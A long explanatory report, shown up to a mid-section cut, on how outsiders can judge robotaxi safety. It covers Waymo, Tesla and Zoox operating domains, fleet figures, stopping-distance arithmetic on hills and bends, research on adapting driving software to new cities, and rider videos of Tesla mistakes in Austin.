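# Robotaxis on unfamiliar roads: what public observation and crash reports can show about their safety

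## What robotaxis are and where they are allowed to drive

A robotaxi is a taxi that an automated system drives, with or without an employee on board. Passengers call one with a phone app, and in a growing number of cities the car arrives with nobody at the wheel. Waymo, the largest operator in the United States, began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project and now belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet. Tesla and Zoox, which Amazon owns, operate smaller services. In China, the search company Baidu runs Apollo Go.

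Outsiders can judge how well these cars drive from riders' videos, hobbyists' vehicle counts, and company figures on mileage and crashes. Companies publish these figures partly because a federal order requires them to report certain crashes. The sources often disagree, partly for reasons that have little to do with driving. Some accounts describe cars with an employee watching the road, while others describe cars with no one in them. Similarly, a "new road" may be new to the rider or new to the software.

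### Who is driving

SAE International, an engineering society, sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5, by how the human and the system divide the work. Through Level 2, the human is the driver because they must watch the road throughout, even if the car steers and brakes by itself for long stretches. At Level 3, the system drives but can alert a person to take over. A Level 4 system does all the driving within certain conditions, and if it cannot continue, it must bring the car to a safe stop without a person taking over. A Level 5 system does the same without limits on conditions, and no company operates a car with one.

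A robotaxi with no one at the wheel is a Level 4 vehicle. Full Self-Driving (Supervised), the software Tesla sells to ordinary owners, is Level 2. The difference between these levels is whether a human is responsible for the driving, not how skilled the software is. A slow shuttle that only drives around one parking lot is Level 4 if no human is responsible for it, while a car that crosses a continent with a driver supervising it is Level 2.

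*Driverless operation* means driving with no human in the car who is responsible for taking over. Before that stage, an operator puts a *safety monitor* on board, an employee who can intervene or stop the car. If a car with a monitor drives for a year without a crash, that is evidence about the car and the monitor together, and nobody outside the company can tell how often the monitor stepped in.

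A driverless car has no one in the driver's seat, but it still relies on people. Staff outside the car routinely provide *remote assistance*, which ranges from answering a question, such as which way to go around a blocked lane, to, with some operators, steering the car. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, counts 161,824 remote-assistance stops by Waymo cars in California in the third quarter of 2026, or 4.9 per thousand miles, based on filings with the state's Public Utilities Commission. A stop does not necessarily mean that the car made a mistake.

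### The operational design domain

A Level 4 car can drive itself only under certain conditions, called its *operational design domain*, or ODD. California's regulations define the ODD as the conditions in which the manufacturer designed the system to work properly, including geography, road type, speed range, weather and time of day. The operator writes the ODD, and in California the Department of Motor Vehicles must then approve it.

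Waymo lists a broad range of driving conditions for its cars in *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), a filing to the Public Utilities Commission. They include freeways, city streets, rural roads, parking lots and driveways, at all speed limits and all hours, in all rain and fog. The only weather excluded is widespread snow or ice on the roadway. However, a map in the filing limits the cars to part of the state, and Waymo can tighten the limits for some or all of its cars whenever it likes, based on time of day, weather or particular road features.

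Waymo uses that freedom. In 2026 it took its cars off freeways for more than two months, although freeways stayed in its approved ODD. By Hubbard's account, the cars went back only at the end of July. The approved ODD is therefore an outer limit, and the limits in use on a given day may be much narrower and are harder for an outsider to find out.

If a Waymo car meets conditions outside its limits, it is designed to reach a *minimal risk condition*, which usually means pulling over and stopping somewhere safe. A car may not always recognize that it has left its limits. Waymo's California domain includes all rain, but heavy rain can leave standing water, and in May 2026 Waymo suspended service in Atlanta after its cars failed to handle flooding.

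A regulator approves a territory, and the operator chooses a *service area* within it, often called a "geofence", where the app will accept trips. The cars use only some of the streets in that area. Hubbard found that the territory in Waymo's California filing had grown in one quarter from 1,796 census tracts in five counties to 6,298 tracts in 18 counties. The state redacts the number of trips in each tract, so the larger figure shows only where Waymo is allowed to drive and perhaps plans to.

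Service areas change quickly. In one week in October, Waymo extended its Los Angeles zone down the coast to Torrance and its San Diego zone north to La Jolla, nearly doubled its coverage in eastern Orlando, and expanded in Nashville and the San Francisco Bay Area (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

An empty car seen in Torrance that week was still inside the operator's chosen limits because the operator had moved the boundary, though a passerby might well have thought the car had left its test zone. Engineering does not always determine where the boundary goes. When Tesla enlarged its Houston zone the same month, it drew the boundary in the shape of a rocket. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla makes another joke of its Robotaxi geofence expansion*, counted 34 cars to cover the zone, which was then about 250 square miles, or about one car for every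 seven square miles. A boundary like that shows where a company is willing to send a car, but it is poor evidence of how much driving the company has done there.

State law also affects where robotaxis operate. Most Tesla robotaxis run in Texas and Florida. Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that these states restrict them less than others do.

### From the test track to an empty driver's seat

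Operators first test their cars in simulation and on closed tracks, where staff can repeatedly have a dummy step off the curb. They then test on public roads with a trained specialist on board. Waymo next removes the specialist but carries only its own employees. It then admits members of the public from a waiting list, and later opens the app to anyone. In Dallas and Houston, the waiting-list stage ran from February to August 2026.

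Different parts of a city can be at different stages. When Waymo opened its Dallas service to everyone, it had not yet begun driverless testing on the city's freeways. A new vehicle model also goes back to an earlier stage. In July, Waymo was running its first Hyundai cars with specialists aboard, although its software had already driven hundreds of millions of miles in other models.

The steps to commercial service now take less time. In California, Waymo needed four permissions from the Public Utilities Commission. It received the first in July 2019 and the last, which allowed paid rides with nobody at the wheel, in August 2023. In early July 2026, the company was still preparing to take the specialists out of its cars in Denver, San Diego and Tampa. It opened commercial service in all three cities on September 1.

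Tesla's rollout looked less orderly from outside. It began in Austin in June 2025 with ten to twelve Model Y cars, all with safety monitors. *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James, 2026) reports 380,000 unsupervised miles by late July 2026, but on August 20 Bonk (2026), in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*, could still only infer that the Austin fleet was operating without monitors. Two weeks later, Tesla put the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, on the city's streets.

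Zoox designed its vehicle without driver's controls, so it needed an exemption from federal rules written for vehicles with human drivers. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, granted the exemption in July 2026. According to Claims Journal's *Amazon's Zoox Wins First US Approval for Paid Robotaxis Without Human Controls* (2026), Zoox may deploy up to 2,500 vehicles in each of the next two years. In return, it must publish maps of where the vehicles run, keep its remote operators in the United States, and report crashes and inappropriate stops.

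### The scale at the end of 2026

*Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) reported that Waymo had about 4,000 cars in October 2026 and plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf) adds an interim target of 8,000 by the end of 2026. The cars operate in 15 American metropolitan areas, according to *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (Herger, 2026).

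Waymo does not publish its fleet size by city. Herger (2026), in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat*, cites Bloomberg estimates from around September 1. The table lists these estimates alongside the driverless mileage Waymo reports through June, with areas converted to square miles and rounded.

| Area | Cars | Service area (sq. miles) | Driverless miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco Bay Area | over 1,200 | over 330 | 82.4 million |
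| Los Angeles | over 900 | over 120 | 67.1 million |
| Phoenix | over 500 | over 345 | 92.1 million |
| Austin | over 300 | over 150 | 21.1 million |
| Atlanta | over 200 | over 100 | 8.6 million |

The mileage column adds up to 271.3 million miles, the same total Waymo gives for all its driverless driving, so that total seems to leave out newer cities such as Dallas and Houston. Waymo drove 50.7 million of those miles between April and June, about 3.9 million a week. If it has kept up that pace since, it passed 350 million miles during the autumn.

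Waymo calls these "rider-only" miles, which is misleading because the term means that no human driver was aboard. Often there was no rider either. Hubbard calculates that 47.9% of Waymo's California miles in the third quarter carried no passenger. Empty miles still count as exposure, since an empty car can hit a cyclist as easily as a full one, but they don't measure how much service the public got.

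Tesla's numbers are smaller and less clear. Condon (2026), in *A Storm of Cybercabs*, put its unsupervised fleet at just over 200 cars in six cities in early September. By December, Robotaxi Tracker, a website that compiles company reports and public sightings, listed more than 1,300 Tesla robotaxis, but it did not separate cars with monitors from cars without them. Lambert (2026), in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*, reports that Tesla's best week up to late October had 558,000 driverless miles, a seventh of Waymo's weekly average in the spring. In Austin, Tesla drove more miles than Waymo, 438,000 against 406,000, but that compares Tesla's latest week with Waymo's weekly average for April to June.

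On December 2 Tesla announced ten million "autonomous" miles without saying whether they included supervised driving. It had passed one million unsupervised miles on September 3, and even if it had matched its record week every week until mid-October, it would have reached only about 4.6 million by then. To reach ten million driverless miles by December 2, the fleet would then have had to average about 840,000 a week, about 50% more than its record. That is possible, since Austin mileage grew by 30% in a single week, but it is equally possible that the ten million includes miles driven with monitors, in which case Tesla would have much less driverless experience.

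Zoox's fleet is smaller still, by about a factor of ten, with 105 vehicles in July. Axios' *Zoox's big bet on robotaxis starts in Las Vegas* (2026) reports that Zoox has driven more than three million miles and carried nearly a million riders across Las Vegas, San Francisco, Austin and Miami. Zoox began charging fares in August, but only in Las Vegas.

Apollo Go is the Chinese service closest to Waymo in scale. Baidu reported 3.1 million fully driverless rides for the third quarter of 2025, and a peak above 250,000 a week that October. Waymo gave 4.08 million rides in California alone in the third quarter of 2026, but the comparison is rough because Baidu's figures are a year older and robotaxi services can change a lot in that time.

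### Four meanings of "unfamiliar"

People who doubt robotaxis often ask what happens on an unfamiliar road. This question can mean at least four things, and answering one may not answer the others.

The road may be *outside the operational design domain*, such as a snow-covered street for Waymo or any street beyond the map. The car should then decline the trip, or stop safely if conditions change on the way. The operator has not promised that the car will drive well there.

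A road may be inside a robotaxi's operating domain but present something rare. Zoox recalled its whole fleet in July 2026 because the cars might not detect heavy smoke, particularly at active emergencies. The streets were familiar, but the cars had too little experience of fires on them.

The whole city may be new to the system, with its own lane markings, hills and local driving habits. Waymo writes that its technology transfers well to new places and that it completes a validation process before driving without a human in any new area. Both can be true, though the first is the company's judgment of its own product.

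Finally, a *known road may have changed*. For example, a construction crew may have moved the lanes since the last car came through, making a detailed map of the street wrong. This can happen even in the middle of the oldest service area, on a block the fleet has driven many times.

A road can be unfamiliar to the passenger without being unfamiliar in any of these four senses. A steep, winding street with no center line may alarm a visitor who films the ride, yet be the best-tested street the car drives that day. How a car handles poor markings depends on its sensors and maps. Tesla relies on cameras alone for sensing, while Waymo and Zoox also use radar and lidar, which measures distance by laser.

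### Three meanings of "safe"

"Safe" also has more than one meaning. Most often it means few crashes per mile, but that rate depends heavily on what counts as a crash. California's Public Utilities Commission counts any contact, however slight, and by that definition Hubbard puts Waymo's rate in the state at 6.0 collisions per million miles in the third quarter of 2026. Waymo's own rate for crashes in which anyone reported an injury is 0.67 per million miles, across its five main areas and all years to June. The places and periods differ, but most of the ninefold gap comes from the definition.

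"Safer" can also mean having *milder crashes*. Among Waymo's reported collisions, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, 41% changed the speed of either vehicle by less than one mile per hour, which typically leaves a dent or a scratch. A fleet could have many minor crashes and very few serious injuries, or the reverse, so whether it is "safer" than another fleet depends on which of these is counted.

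The remaining sense is *lawful, predictable driving*, which crash counts may not capture at all. Robotaxis have driven past stopped school buses and into construction zones, and have frozen at busy intersections. In July 2026 NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, wrote to developers about "a clear pattern" of driverless cars getting in the way of police and other emergency crews. A car that blocks a fire engine for five minutes without hitting anything or directly injuring anyone will not appear in any table of collisions. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, Waymo's collisions in California fell from 291 to 201, on 18% more miles, while complaints went up.

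## How a driverless car handles unmarked, winding and hilly roads

Lane markings show drivers which part of the road is theirs, where it leads, and roughly where everyone else will be. Many residential streets and country roads never had markings, and on others the paint has worn off. Drivers there go by the curb, the parked cars and local habit. A driverless car also needs substitutes for markings, and developers disagree about whether to store them in a map beforehand or have the car find them as it drives.

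### Driving without lane lines

The software first has to work out where the car is. Satellite positioning alone isn't reliable enough because the signal can weaken, so Waymo matches live sensor readings against a detailed map it made earlier. On an unmarked street, the curbs and signs in the map can serve as reference points in place of lane lines. A car without such a map has to work out its position relative to whatever its sensors detect at that moment.

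Lidar and cameras can both detect the edge of a road that has a curb, because the curb is a clear step. Where asphalt crumbles into gravel or grass, there may be no step, only a change in color and texture, which fallen leaves can hide.

The software has to choose a path between the edges of the road. To keep to the right half when there is no center line, each driver has to judge where the center is, and a row of parked cars on one side shifts it. Two drivers who judge it differently may each think the other has crossed the center.

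Other drivers are also harder to predict on unmarked roads, because there are no lanes for them to follow. Prediction software often considers only the most likely movement of each road user. In *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst*, Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova (2026) point out that such software struggles with rare events and often leaves out road users who are hidden from view. Their planner, the part of the software that chooses the car's path and speed, works out every position a hidden but law-abiding vehicle could have reached and keeps the car able to avoid all of them.

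The car sets its speed last because it should go slower the less certain the road edge, the path or the view is. It then repeats the whole cycle, which happens every fifth of a second in the planner that Nyberg and colleagues built.

### Detailed maps or cameras first

Waymo's cars rely on maps made before the trip for much of the information they need about a road. According to Waymo (2020), staff map a new area by driving sensor-equipped cars down each street while lidar records the surroundings in three dimensions. The company then processes the recording into a map that includes speed limits, lane lines and traffic signals.

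The case for mapping roads in advance is strongest where the road has few visible cues. If the lane paint has faded, the map still shows the lane. The map also includes things the sensors may not detect from the car's position, such as a stop sign facing drivers on the cross street. Waymo's *Building maps for self driving car* (2016) adds that with the permanent features already mapped, the software can focus on moving objects.

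Using lidar and radar is a separate choice from using maps, although cars that use maps usually have these sensors too. Rain or dirt can limit a camera's view, and CleanTechnica's *6th Generation Waymo Driver Launches into Life* (2026) reports Waymo's claim that lidar and radar then compensate. Waymo (2026) says its newest system will let it expand into places with extreme winter weather.

Maps take a lot of labor to make and can go out of date. According to *Online Mapping for Autonomous Driving* (2025), staff must annotate the road's geometry to the centimeter and then check the result, and reliably detecting every later change is still an unsolved problem. Waymo's cars report changes they detect, and its mapping team sends the correction to the whole fleet, but the first car to reach a changed road still has the old map.

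Tesla chose to rely less on maps. *Tesla "full" self driving beta is out, I talk about it*, a blog post by a former member of Google's car project, describes the first test version as relying on cameras, radar and minimal maps, and notes that early videos showed it on small streets with no markings. Tesla has since dropped the radar. The case for this approach is that no survey crew has to visit a road before the car can drive there, and it matters less if roadworks make a map out of date.

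Cameras may also be better than lidar at some things, such as detecting potholes. Momenta, a Chinese developer, opened a free robotaxi trial in Munich with Uber in November 2026, with a person in the driver's seat. In DoNews' *方向盘自己转动的下午* (2026), a favorable account of a ride there, Momenta's engineers say that lidar often misses potholes, which are hollows with blurred edges. They trained a camera-only model on features from more than ten thousand potholes. The article doesn't report how often the car detects potholes, so it offers little evidence that cameras do better.

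When lane markings fade, a camera-first car loses one of its main cues and has to rely on curbs, parked cars and the traffic ahead. This affects a mapped car much less, but if its map is out of date, its stored lane may run through a barrier. In *Navigating construction*, Kodiak, a company that automates trucks, describes a compromise in which the truck uses low-resolution maps and follows the lane markings when the two disagree. Kodiak argues that robotaxis can manage without this approach because staff can rescue a stuck car fairly easily and reroute the others, whereas a truck on a highway has to get through.

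Both methods can fail at once in a construction zone if the crew has moved the lanes but not yet repainted them. The car then has to go by cones, signs and people. Hogan reports in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that Waymo's November 2026 recall concerned closed freeway lanes and intersections where someone directs traffic by hand. The usual layout and rules no longer apply in either situation.

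On a quiet, unmarked street that hasn't changed in years, the mapped car should have the advantage, but outside observers can't easily tell how large it is. Waymo and Tesla differ in sensors, software, mileage and supervision as well as maps, so a difference in how their cars behave on such a street can't be attributed to the map alone.

### Bends, crests and stopping distance

On a winding or hilly road the lane may be perfectly clear and the trouble is what lies beyond the visible part of it. The basic rule is that a car should be able to stop within the road it can see. Highway engineers call the length this takes *stopping sight distance*. TxDOT's *Sight Distance*, from the design manual of the Texas Department of Transportation, splits it into the distance the car covers before the brakes go on and the distance it covers while braking. In metric units, with a term for slope:

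d = vt + v²/(2(a + gG))

Here v is the speed, t the reaction time, a the braking rate on level ground, g the acceleration due to gravity (9.81 m/s²), and G the grade, which is negative downhill. A 10% downgrade means G = −0.10.

At 35 mph (15.6 meters per second), the car needs about 75 meters to stop on a level road, assuming the standard design values of a 2.5-second delay before braking and a deceleration of 3.4 m/s². It travels 39 meters before braking and 36 meters while braking. On a 10% downgrade, gravity cancels nearly 1 m/s² of the braking, which increases the braking distance to 51 meters and the total to 90. The Texas tables give similar totals of 246 feet (75 meters) on a level road and 287 feet (87 meters) on a 9% downgrade.

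Automated systems can react faster. *Autonomous Vehicles and Vertical Road Design* (2026) uses reaction times of 0.5 and 0.2 seconds, drawn from earlier literature. Putting them into the formula gives these distances at 35 mph:

| Reaction time | Level road | 10% downgrade |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 seconds | 75 m | 90 m |
| 0.5 seconds | 44 m | 58 m |
| 0.2 seconds | 39 m | 54 m |

The hill adds about 15 meters to the stopping distance in every row. That is a fifth more for the slow reaction and a third more for the half-second reaction, so a robotaxi that drives downhill as it does on flat road loses a larger share of its margin than a human would.

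The table also overstates the robotaxi's advantage, because it uses a human reaction time of 2.5 seconds. That is a cautious allowance for road builders, and most drivers are quicker. The Federal Highway Administration's guide *Engineering and Technical Concepts* puts normal reaction times at 0.75 to 1.5 seconds. It estimates that an average driver, reacting in 1.1 seconds and braking at 5.4 m/s², stops from 35 mph in 135 feet (41 meters). A robotaxi that reacted in half a second and braked equally hard would need about 31 meters. The 10-meter difference is two car lengths and may be enough to prevent a collision, but it is a third of the gap in the table.

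The gap widens again when people see poorly. National Academies' *Sight Distance* (2025) gives a reaction time of five seconds or more for an unexpected obstacle in poor visibility. At 35 mph, a car travels at least 78 meters in that time, before the driver brakes. Lidar supplies its own light, so darkness alone should affect it little, but fog and heavy rain affect it more. The automated reaction times are also assumptions that *Autonomous Vehicles and Vertical Road Design* does not test on real roads, and a car may take longer to recognize something unusual than something ordinary.

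FHWA gives a braking deceleration of 0.15 g on ice, and a 10% downgrade reduces that by two-thirds. A car that reacts in half a second therefore needs about 91 meters to stop from 35 mph on level ice and more than 250 meters on an icy 10% downgrade.

#### What a crest hides

At the top of a hill, the height of a driverless car's sensors matters more than their range. Waymo (2024) says its sixth-generation sensors reach up to 500 meters, but lidar can't pass through a hill. By the usual formula for crests, sight distance grows with the sum of the square roots of the sensor's height and the object's height. A lidar 1.8 meters above the road would therefore detect another car's taillights, 0.6 meters up, from about 17% farther away than a driver whose eyes are at 1.08 meters.

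On roads built to current standards, a driverless car's lidar may see far enough over a crest for the car to stop in time. *Sight Distance of Automated Vehicle Considering Highway Vertical* simulated lidar on such roads and found that it could see at least as far on crests as in dips or on steady slopes. Old city streets can have much sharper crests than current standards allow, which may hide a stopped car until it is too late to avoid it.

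Nyberg and colleagues simulated that case. A car approaches a crest on a single lane at 14 meters per second (31 mph), aiming for 15, while its view shrinks from 50 meters to 15. In one version of the test, a stopped car waits just out of sight. They ran three planners:

- One ignored everything it couldn't see. It held its speed and could not stop in time.
- Another was the same planner with a safety filter that checked for possible hidden vehicles. For two seconds the filter did nothing, and then it braked hard, whether or not there was a car. If the road was clear, the car sped up again until the filter next cut in.
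- The last took hidden vehicles into account from the start. It slowed early, needed no emergency braking, and still stopped when the car appeared.

The simulated car could brake at 5 m/s² after a delay of 0.2 seconds, so it had to slow to about 25 mph to be able to stop within 15 meters. A passenger in the second car would report phantom braking, while one in the third would probably notice nothing or think the car a bit timid. The test is simple, with one lane and perfect detection of everything in view, but it shows that a car with working sensors can brake hard on an empty hill because it planned too late for a real blind spot.

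The best planner also had the shape of the road beforehand, an advantage that matters for the argument about maps. A mapped car has that information before it reaches the hill, while a camera-first car has to estimate the shape of the crest as it approaches.

#### Bends

A wall or hedge on the inside of a bend shortens the view in the same way. If a bend has a radius of 50 meters and a wall stands 3 meters inside the car's path, about 35 meters of road are visible. The stopping formula then allows about 20 mph with a 2.5-second reaction time and about 31 mph with a half-second reaction time.

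At 31 on that bend, though, the sideways acceleration is nearly 0.4 g, which is uncomfortable for passengers and leaves little grip to spare in the wet. Quick reactions don't help, because the limit depends on speed, radius, banking and tire grip. A robotaxi should therefore take tight bends at about the speed of a considerate human driver, and one that goes much faster is probably using up its spare grip.

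### Streets too narrow for two cars

Many older two-way streets have room for only one vehicle between parked cars. A robotaxi there must see far enough ahead for both it and an oncoming car to stop. If both are traveling at 20 mph on level road, a robotaxi that reacts in half a second needs 16 meters to stop, and an oncoming driver who reacts in 2.5 seconds, the design value, needs 34. The robotaxi must therefore see 50 meters ahead. On the walled bend above, the same requirement lowers its speed from 31 mph to about 15.

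Once both vehicles have stopped, one has to give way. Drivers settle this by who is nearer a gap or who slowed first, or by flashing their headlights or waving. A robotaxi can signal fairly clearly by slowing early and pulling into a gap, but it has nobody in the driver's seat to wave. It also has to judge whether the other driver has stopped to let it through or for another reason, such as looking at a phone.

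*Integrating occlusion awareness in urban motion prediction for enhanced autonomous vehicle navigation* (2024) simulated a related problem, in which a robot car could pass a car stopped in its lane only by using the oncoming lane. With a planner that ignored hidden traffic, the robot car waited for the one oncoming car it could detect and then pulled out. It then found no safe way to continue and stopped in the oncoming lane. With a planner that allowed for a hidden car, it stayed behind the stopped car, almost at a standstill, until that car drove off.

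The careful planner did well partly because the obstruction moved. The same caution could leave a robotaxi waiting indefinitely behind an empty delivery van. To get past, it has to edge out for a better view and accept some risk, as human drivers do on such streets every day. No setting removes both the risk of meeting someone and the risk of blocking the street.

### What happens when the system is unsure

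The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (August 2026) reported that Waymo's cars kept meeting situations they had no set response for as the company expanded. In such a situation, a robotaxi can slow down, stop, ask for help, take another route, or wait for someone to fetch it, roughly in order of increasing disruption to the trip.

Slowing down gives the sensors more time and shortens the stopping distance. This is usually the right response, though it may look like hesitation from the sidewalk.

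Of all the things a driverless car does, bystanders are most likely to mistake stopping for a breakdown. A car with its hazard lights on in the middle of an empty lane looks broken, even when it is doing what its designers intended. An intended stop can still do harm, because where a car stops matters as much as whether it stops. Stopping in the oncoming lane or across a fire station's driveway is a fault even if the car was designed to do it.

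People outside the car can't see it *asking remote staff* for help. Waymo (2023) therefore added loudspeaker messages that let a stopped car announce that staff are working to get it moving or that it is rerouting.

The order of these steps matters because the connection has a delay. *LAVQA* (2025) modeled what a remote helper would see as a collision developed in three scenarios, one of them a merge. With a delay of 100 milliseconds, the warning came late but in time. At 300 milliseconds in one scenario, and beyond 200 in another, the helper would see the risk begin but would not see that it had become serious until after the impact. Remote staff are therefore far more useful to a car that has already stopped than to one about to crash.

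*Rerouting* results in a U-turn, a detour or a longer trip. Waymo tells riders to expect this when a car meets a situation that is difficult to navigate. Someone who sees a robotaxi approach a narrow street and turn away may well think it is lost.

*Recovery*, when staff come to drive or tow the car away, is the step that a bystander can fairly call a failure, because the system couldn't finish the trip. It isn't necessarily a safety failure.

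Most clips of robotaxis in trouble, including the failures filmed in Houston and Austin, show only one moment in this sequence, so the viewer has to guess at the rest. Recoveries also affect the statistics, because if the operator responds by keeping its other cars off the street, the fleet drives fewer miles on the kind of road that is hardest for it.

### Research on driving in new cities

Knowing a road in advance is expensive, so researchers have looked for cheaper ways to prepare software for a new city. Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, asked whether a map could replace recordings of local drivers. Their method, NOMAD, works in three steps:

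1. They trained a driving policy, the program that picks the car's next move, to imitate human drivers in 3,200 recorded scenes from Boston, each nine seconds long.
2. They built a simulator of Singapore from its lane-level map, speed limits and rough traffic density, and filled it with 25,600 generated traffic scenes.
3. They let copies of the policy drive among each other there for a billion steps. A car earned 1 point for reaching its goal and lost 0.75 for a collision and 0.75 for leaving the road. A further penalty grew as the policy moved away from the Boston original, to keep the driving humanlike.

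Moving the driving policy from Boston to Singapore was hard because Singapore drives on the left. Without adaptation, the Boston policy got the car to its goal in 42% of 800 held-back Singapore scenes. After NOMAD training, the best versions did so in 87% to 94%. A policy that imitated 3,200 scenes of real Singapore driving reached 55%.

Most of the improvement came from staying on the road. Failures from leaving the road fell from 36.0% of scenes to 0.9%, and failures from collisions fell from 3.9% to 0.7%. When moved from Singapore to Boston, the unadapted policy kept driving on the left, and in one example it hit an oncoming car head-on within four seconds.

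To check whether extra practice alone explained the gain, Wang and colleagues also ran the same self-play in Boston and tested the result in Singapore. That helped far less, so the software needed practice on the layout of the new city. NOMAD therefore supports the view that maps are worth having, and it is not evidence that a car can drive without one.

The simulation also differs greatly from driving on a real street. The simulator gives each car a correct description of its surroundings, so faded paint, glare and hidden curbs have no effect. Even after training, a little over 1% of the nine-second scenes ended off the road or in a collision, or roughly one every 12 minutes of simulated driving. Wang and colleagues present the method as a cheaper way to adapt software, not as ready for deployment. Their realism score also doesn't directly assess horns or courtesy gestures, which drivers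 rely on in narrow two-way streets.

Other research addresses what NOMAD leaves out. In *CityGen*, Qian, Yang and colleagues (2026) focus on how a new city looks. They built a benchmark with separate training and test cities, then generated training images in a new city's style, laid out according to a detailed road map. They report more robust perception and planning without anyone labeling images from the new city. *Online Mapping for Autonomous Driving* covers software that draws the map from sensor data as the car moves. One example is a campus road under construction, for which the researchers couldn't get a correct map to check the software against. Such software would be most useful on changed roads, but its accuracy is also hardest to measure there.

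Many tests still cover a limited area. *Learning Direct Control Policies with Flow Matching for Autonomous Driving* (2026) warns that learned planners can be brittle on unfamiliar road shapes, but its own 50 real-world scenarios all come from Parma, Italy.

Wayve, a British developer, took its system on a road tour of 500 cities. Wang and colleagues interpret the results as showing that a large model can drive in a new city without local data if the city is similar enough to its training data, but that it needs local recordings where traffic works differently. Momenta's preparation for Munich is consistent with that. The company had been building up its European operation since 2021, and its engineers collected data on German roads to train the system on local signals, bicycle lanes, tram tracks and right-of-way rules. These accounts describe preparation, however, and a successful tour or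 trial is weak evidence of how often the cars would crash in a new city.

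## What rides, videos and fleet trackers show

Rides and videos are the easiest evidence to get, because anyone in a service area can hail a robotaxi and film the trip. Tesla's service has produced a lot of this evidence, partly because many of its first passengers already made videos about the company. The evidence on Waymo is more scattered and is largely visitors' accounts and residents' clips of blocked streets.

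### Seventy-eight videos from Austin

Tesla opened its Austin robotaxi service on June 22, 2025, and clips of mistakes began to circulate almost at once. About two weeks later, the technology newsletter Understanding AI published *What I learned watching 78 videos from Tesla's Austin robotaxis*, which reviews raw footage of more than 16 hours of driving across nearly 100 rides. Pro-Tesla influencers with early access posted all the videos, and every car had a Tesla employee in the front passenger seat as a safety monitor.

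For most of those hours the cars drove without fault, including in rain, in the dark and past construction sites. In one video, a robotaxi came up behind a parked car whose hood and driver's door were open. It waited for a break in the oncoming traffic, then moved partly into the opposite lane to pass with plenty of room. In another, a driver ahead started to turn left but swerved back, and the robotaxi slowed smoothly to let them in. An experienced human would have handled both situations, but earlier versions of Tesla's software might not have.

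The newsletter also counted eight mistakes, all of which it considered fairly minor:

- One car wavered between turning left and going straight, then drove the wrong way in the opposite left-turn lane.
- Three slowed or braked without good cause. One had no visible reason, one seemed to react to a police car in a neighboring parking lot, and one braked hard while driving toward the sun.
- Two stopped in bad places to let passengers out. One chose the middle of an intersection and sat there for another 30 seconds, blocking cross traffic. The other chose a left-turn lane.
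- One was behind a UPS vehicle that began to back up, and the monitor stopped the robotaxi.
- One touched another car with its tire while squeezing past in a parking lot. The monitor eventually slid over and drove it away.

That is about one mistake for every two hours of footage, but it isn't a reliable estimate of Tesla's error rate because the videos weren't a random sample. In two of the eight cases the monitor took over, so nobody knows what the software would have done next. The writer also had no matching 16 hours of human or Waymo driving for comparison. In the smaller amount of Waymo footage the writer watched, one car braked hard and jerked the wheel under an overpass.

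The sample was also small. Fortune reports that a screen in a photo of Tesla's control center showed 112 rides and 499 miles on the opening Sunday, more rides than the 78 videos contain. If the filmed trips were about as long on average, they add up to roughly 450 miles. Tesla's total had reached 7,000 miles by July 23, according to Robotaxi Tracker's *Methodology*.

The footage contains no freeway driving and nothing faster than 43 mph, and it shows mostly ordinary situations. Understanding AI cites a 2022 Waymo paper which found that models trained only to imitate human drivers do well in common situations but make mistakes in rare, dangerous ones. If Tesla's software has that weakness, it would probably still drive smoothly through these 16 hours.

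### Four events, and what the record of each leaves out

#### The oncoming lane, June 2025

The wrong-way drive happened on launch day, with Rob Maurer, a former Tesla podcaster, in the back seat. The car entered an intersection in the left-turn lane with its turn signal on. The steering wheel jerked back and forth, and the blue ribbon showing the car's intended path on its display jumped between turning left and going straight. The car then went straight, into a lane meant for oncoming traffic. It stayed there for about six seconds, according to Reuters' *Tesla's robotaxi peppered with driving mistakes in Texas tests* (2025). Maurer said in the video that it wasn't a safety issue because no vehicles were in sight, although the driver behind honked.

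Maurer filmed from inside the car, so his clip shows the display, which a bystander's clip would have missed. The display suggests that the car's plan was unstable, rather than that the steering failed to follow a good plan, but it doesn't show why the plan kept changing. The road was empty, so the mistake was harmless, and the clip can't show whether the car would have made the same move with a truck coming toward it.

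Experts who commented on the first days' videos drew opposite conclusions. Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University told Reuters that it was "awfully early to have a bunch of videos of erratic and poor driving". He was struck by how soon the mistakes appeared, with only 10 to 20 cars in service. Alain Kornhauser of Princeton thought the cars had handled the situations very well, "likely better than even good drivers". None of the filmed incidents involved a crash. NHTSA contacted Tesla the day after the launch, according to Fortune (2025).

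#### The bollards, August 2026

On August 17, 2026, the Reddit user bladerskb, who regularly rides and films Tesla's driverless cars in Texas, posted a video taken from the front passenger seat of a Model Y in Austin, with nobody in the driver's seat. The car had turned into a triangular corner of an intersection, closed off to traffic by flexible plastic posts. Electrek's *Tesla ‘Robotaxi’ rams through bollards weeks after ‘impeccable’ claim* (2026) reports that the car stopped, crept forward, backed up, crept forward again, waited, and then pushed through the posts with an audible thunk.

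News reports can describe the same short clip differently. Carscoops' *A Tesla Robotaxi Got Boxed In By Bollards* (2026) describes the car as unable to reverse out, and Potter's *Tesla Robotaxi Pushes Through Austin Bollards* says it crept forward "instead of backing out". Electrek says it backed up once. The video, which Carscoops embeds, is therefore a better source than these descriptions for judging whether the car tried to correct itself.

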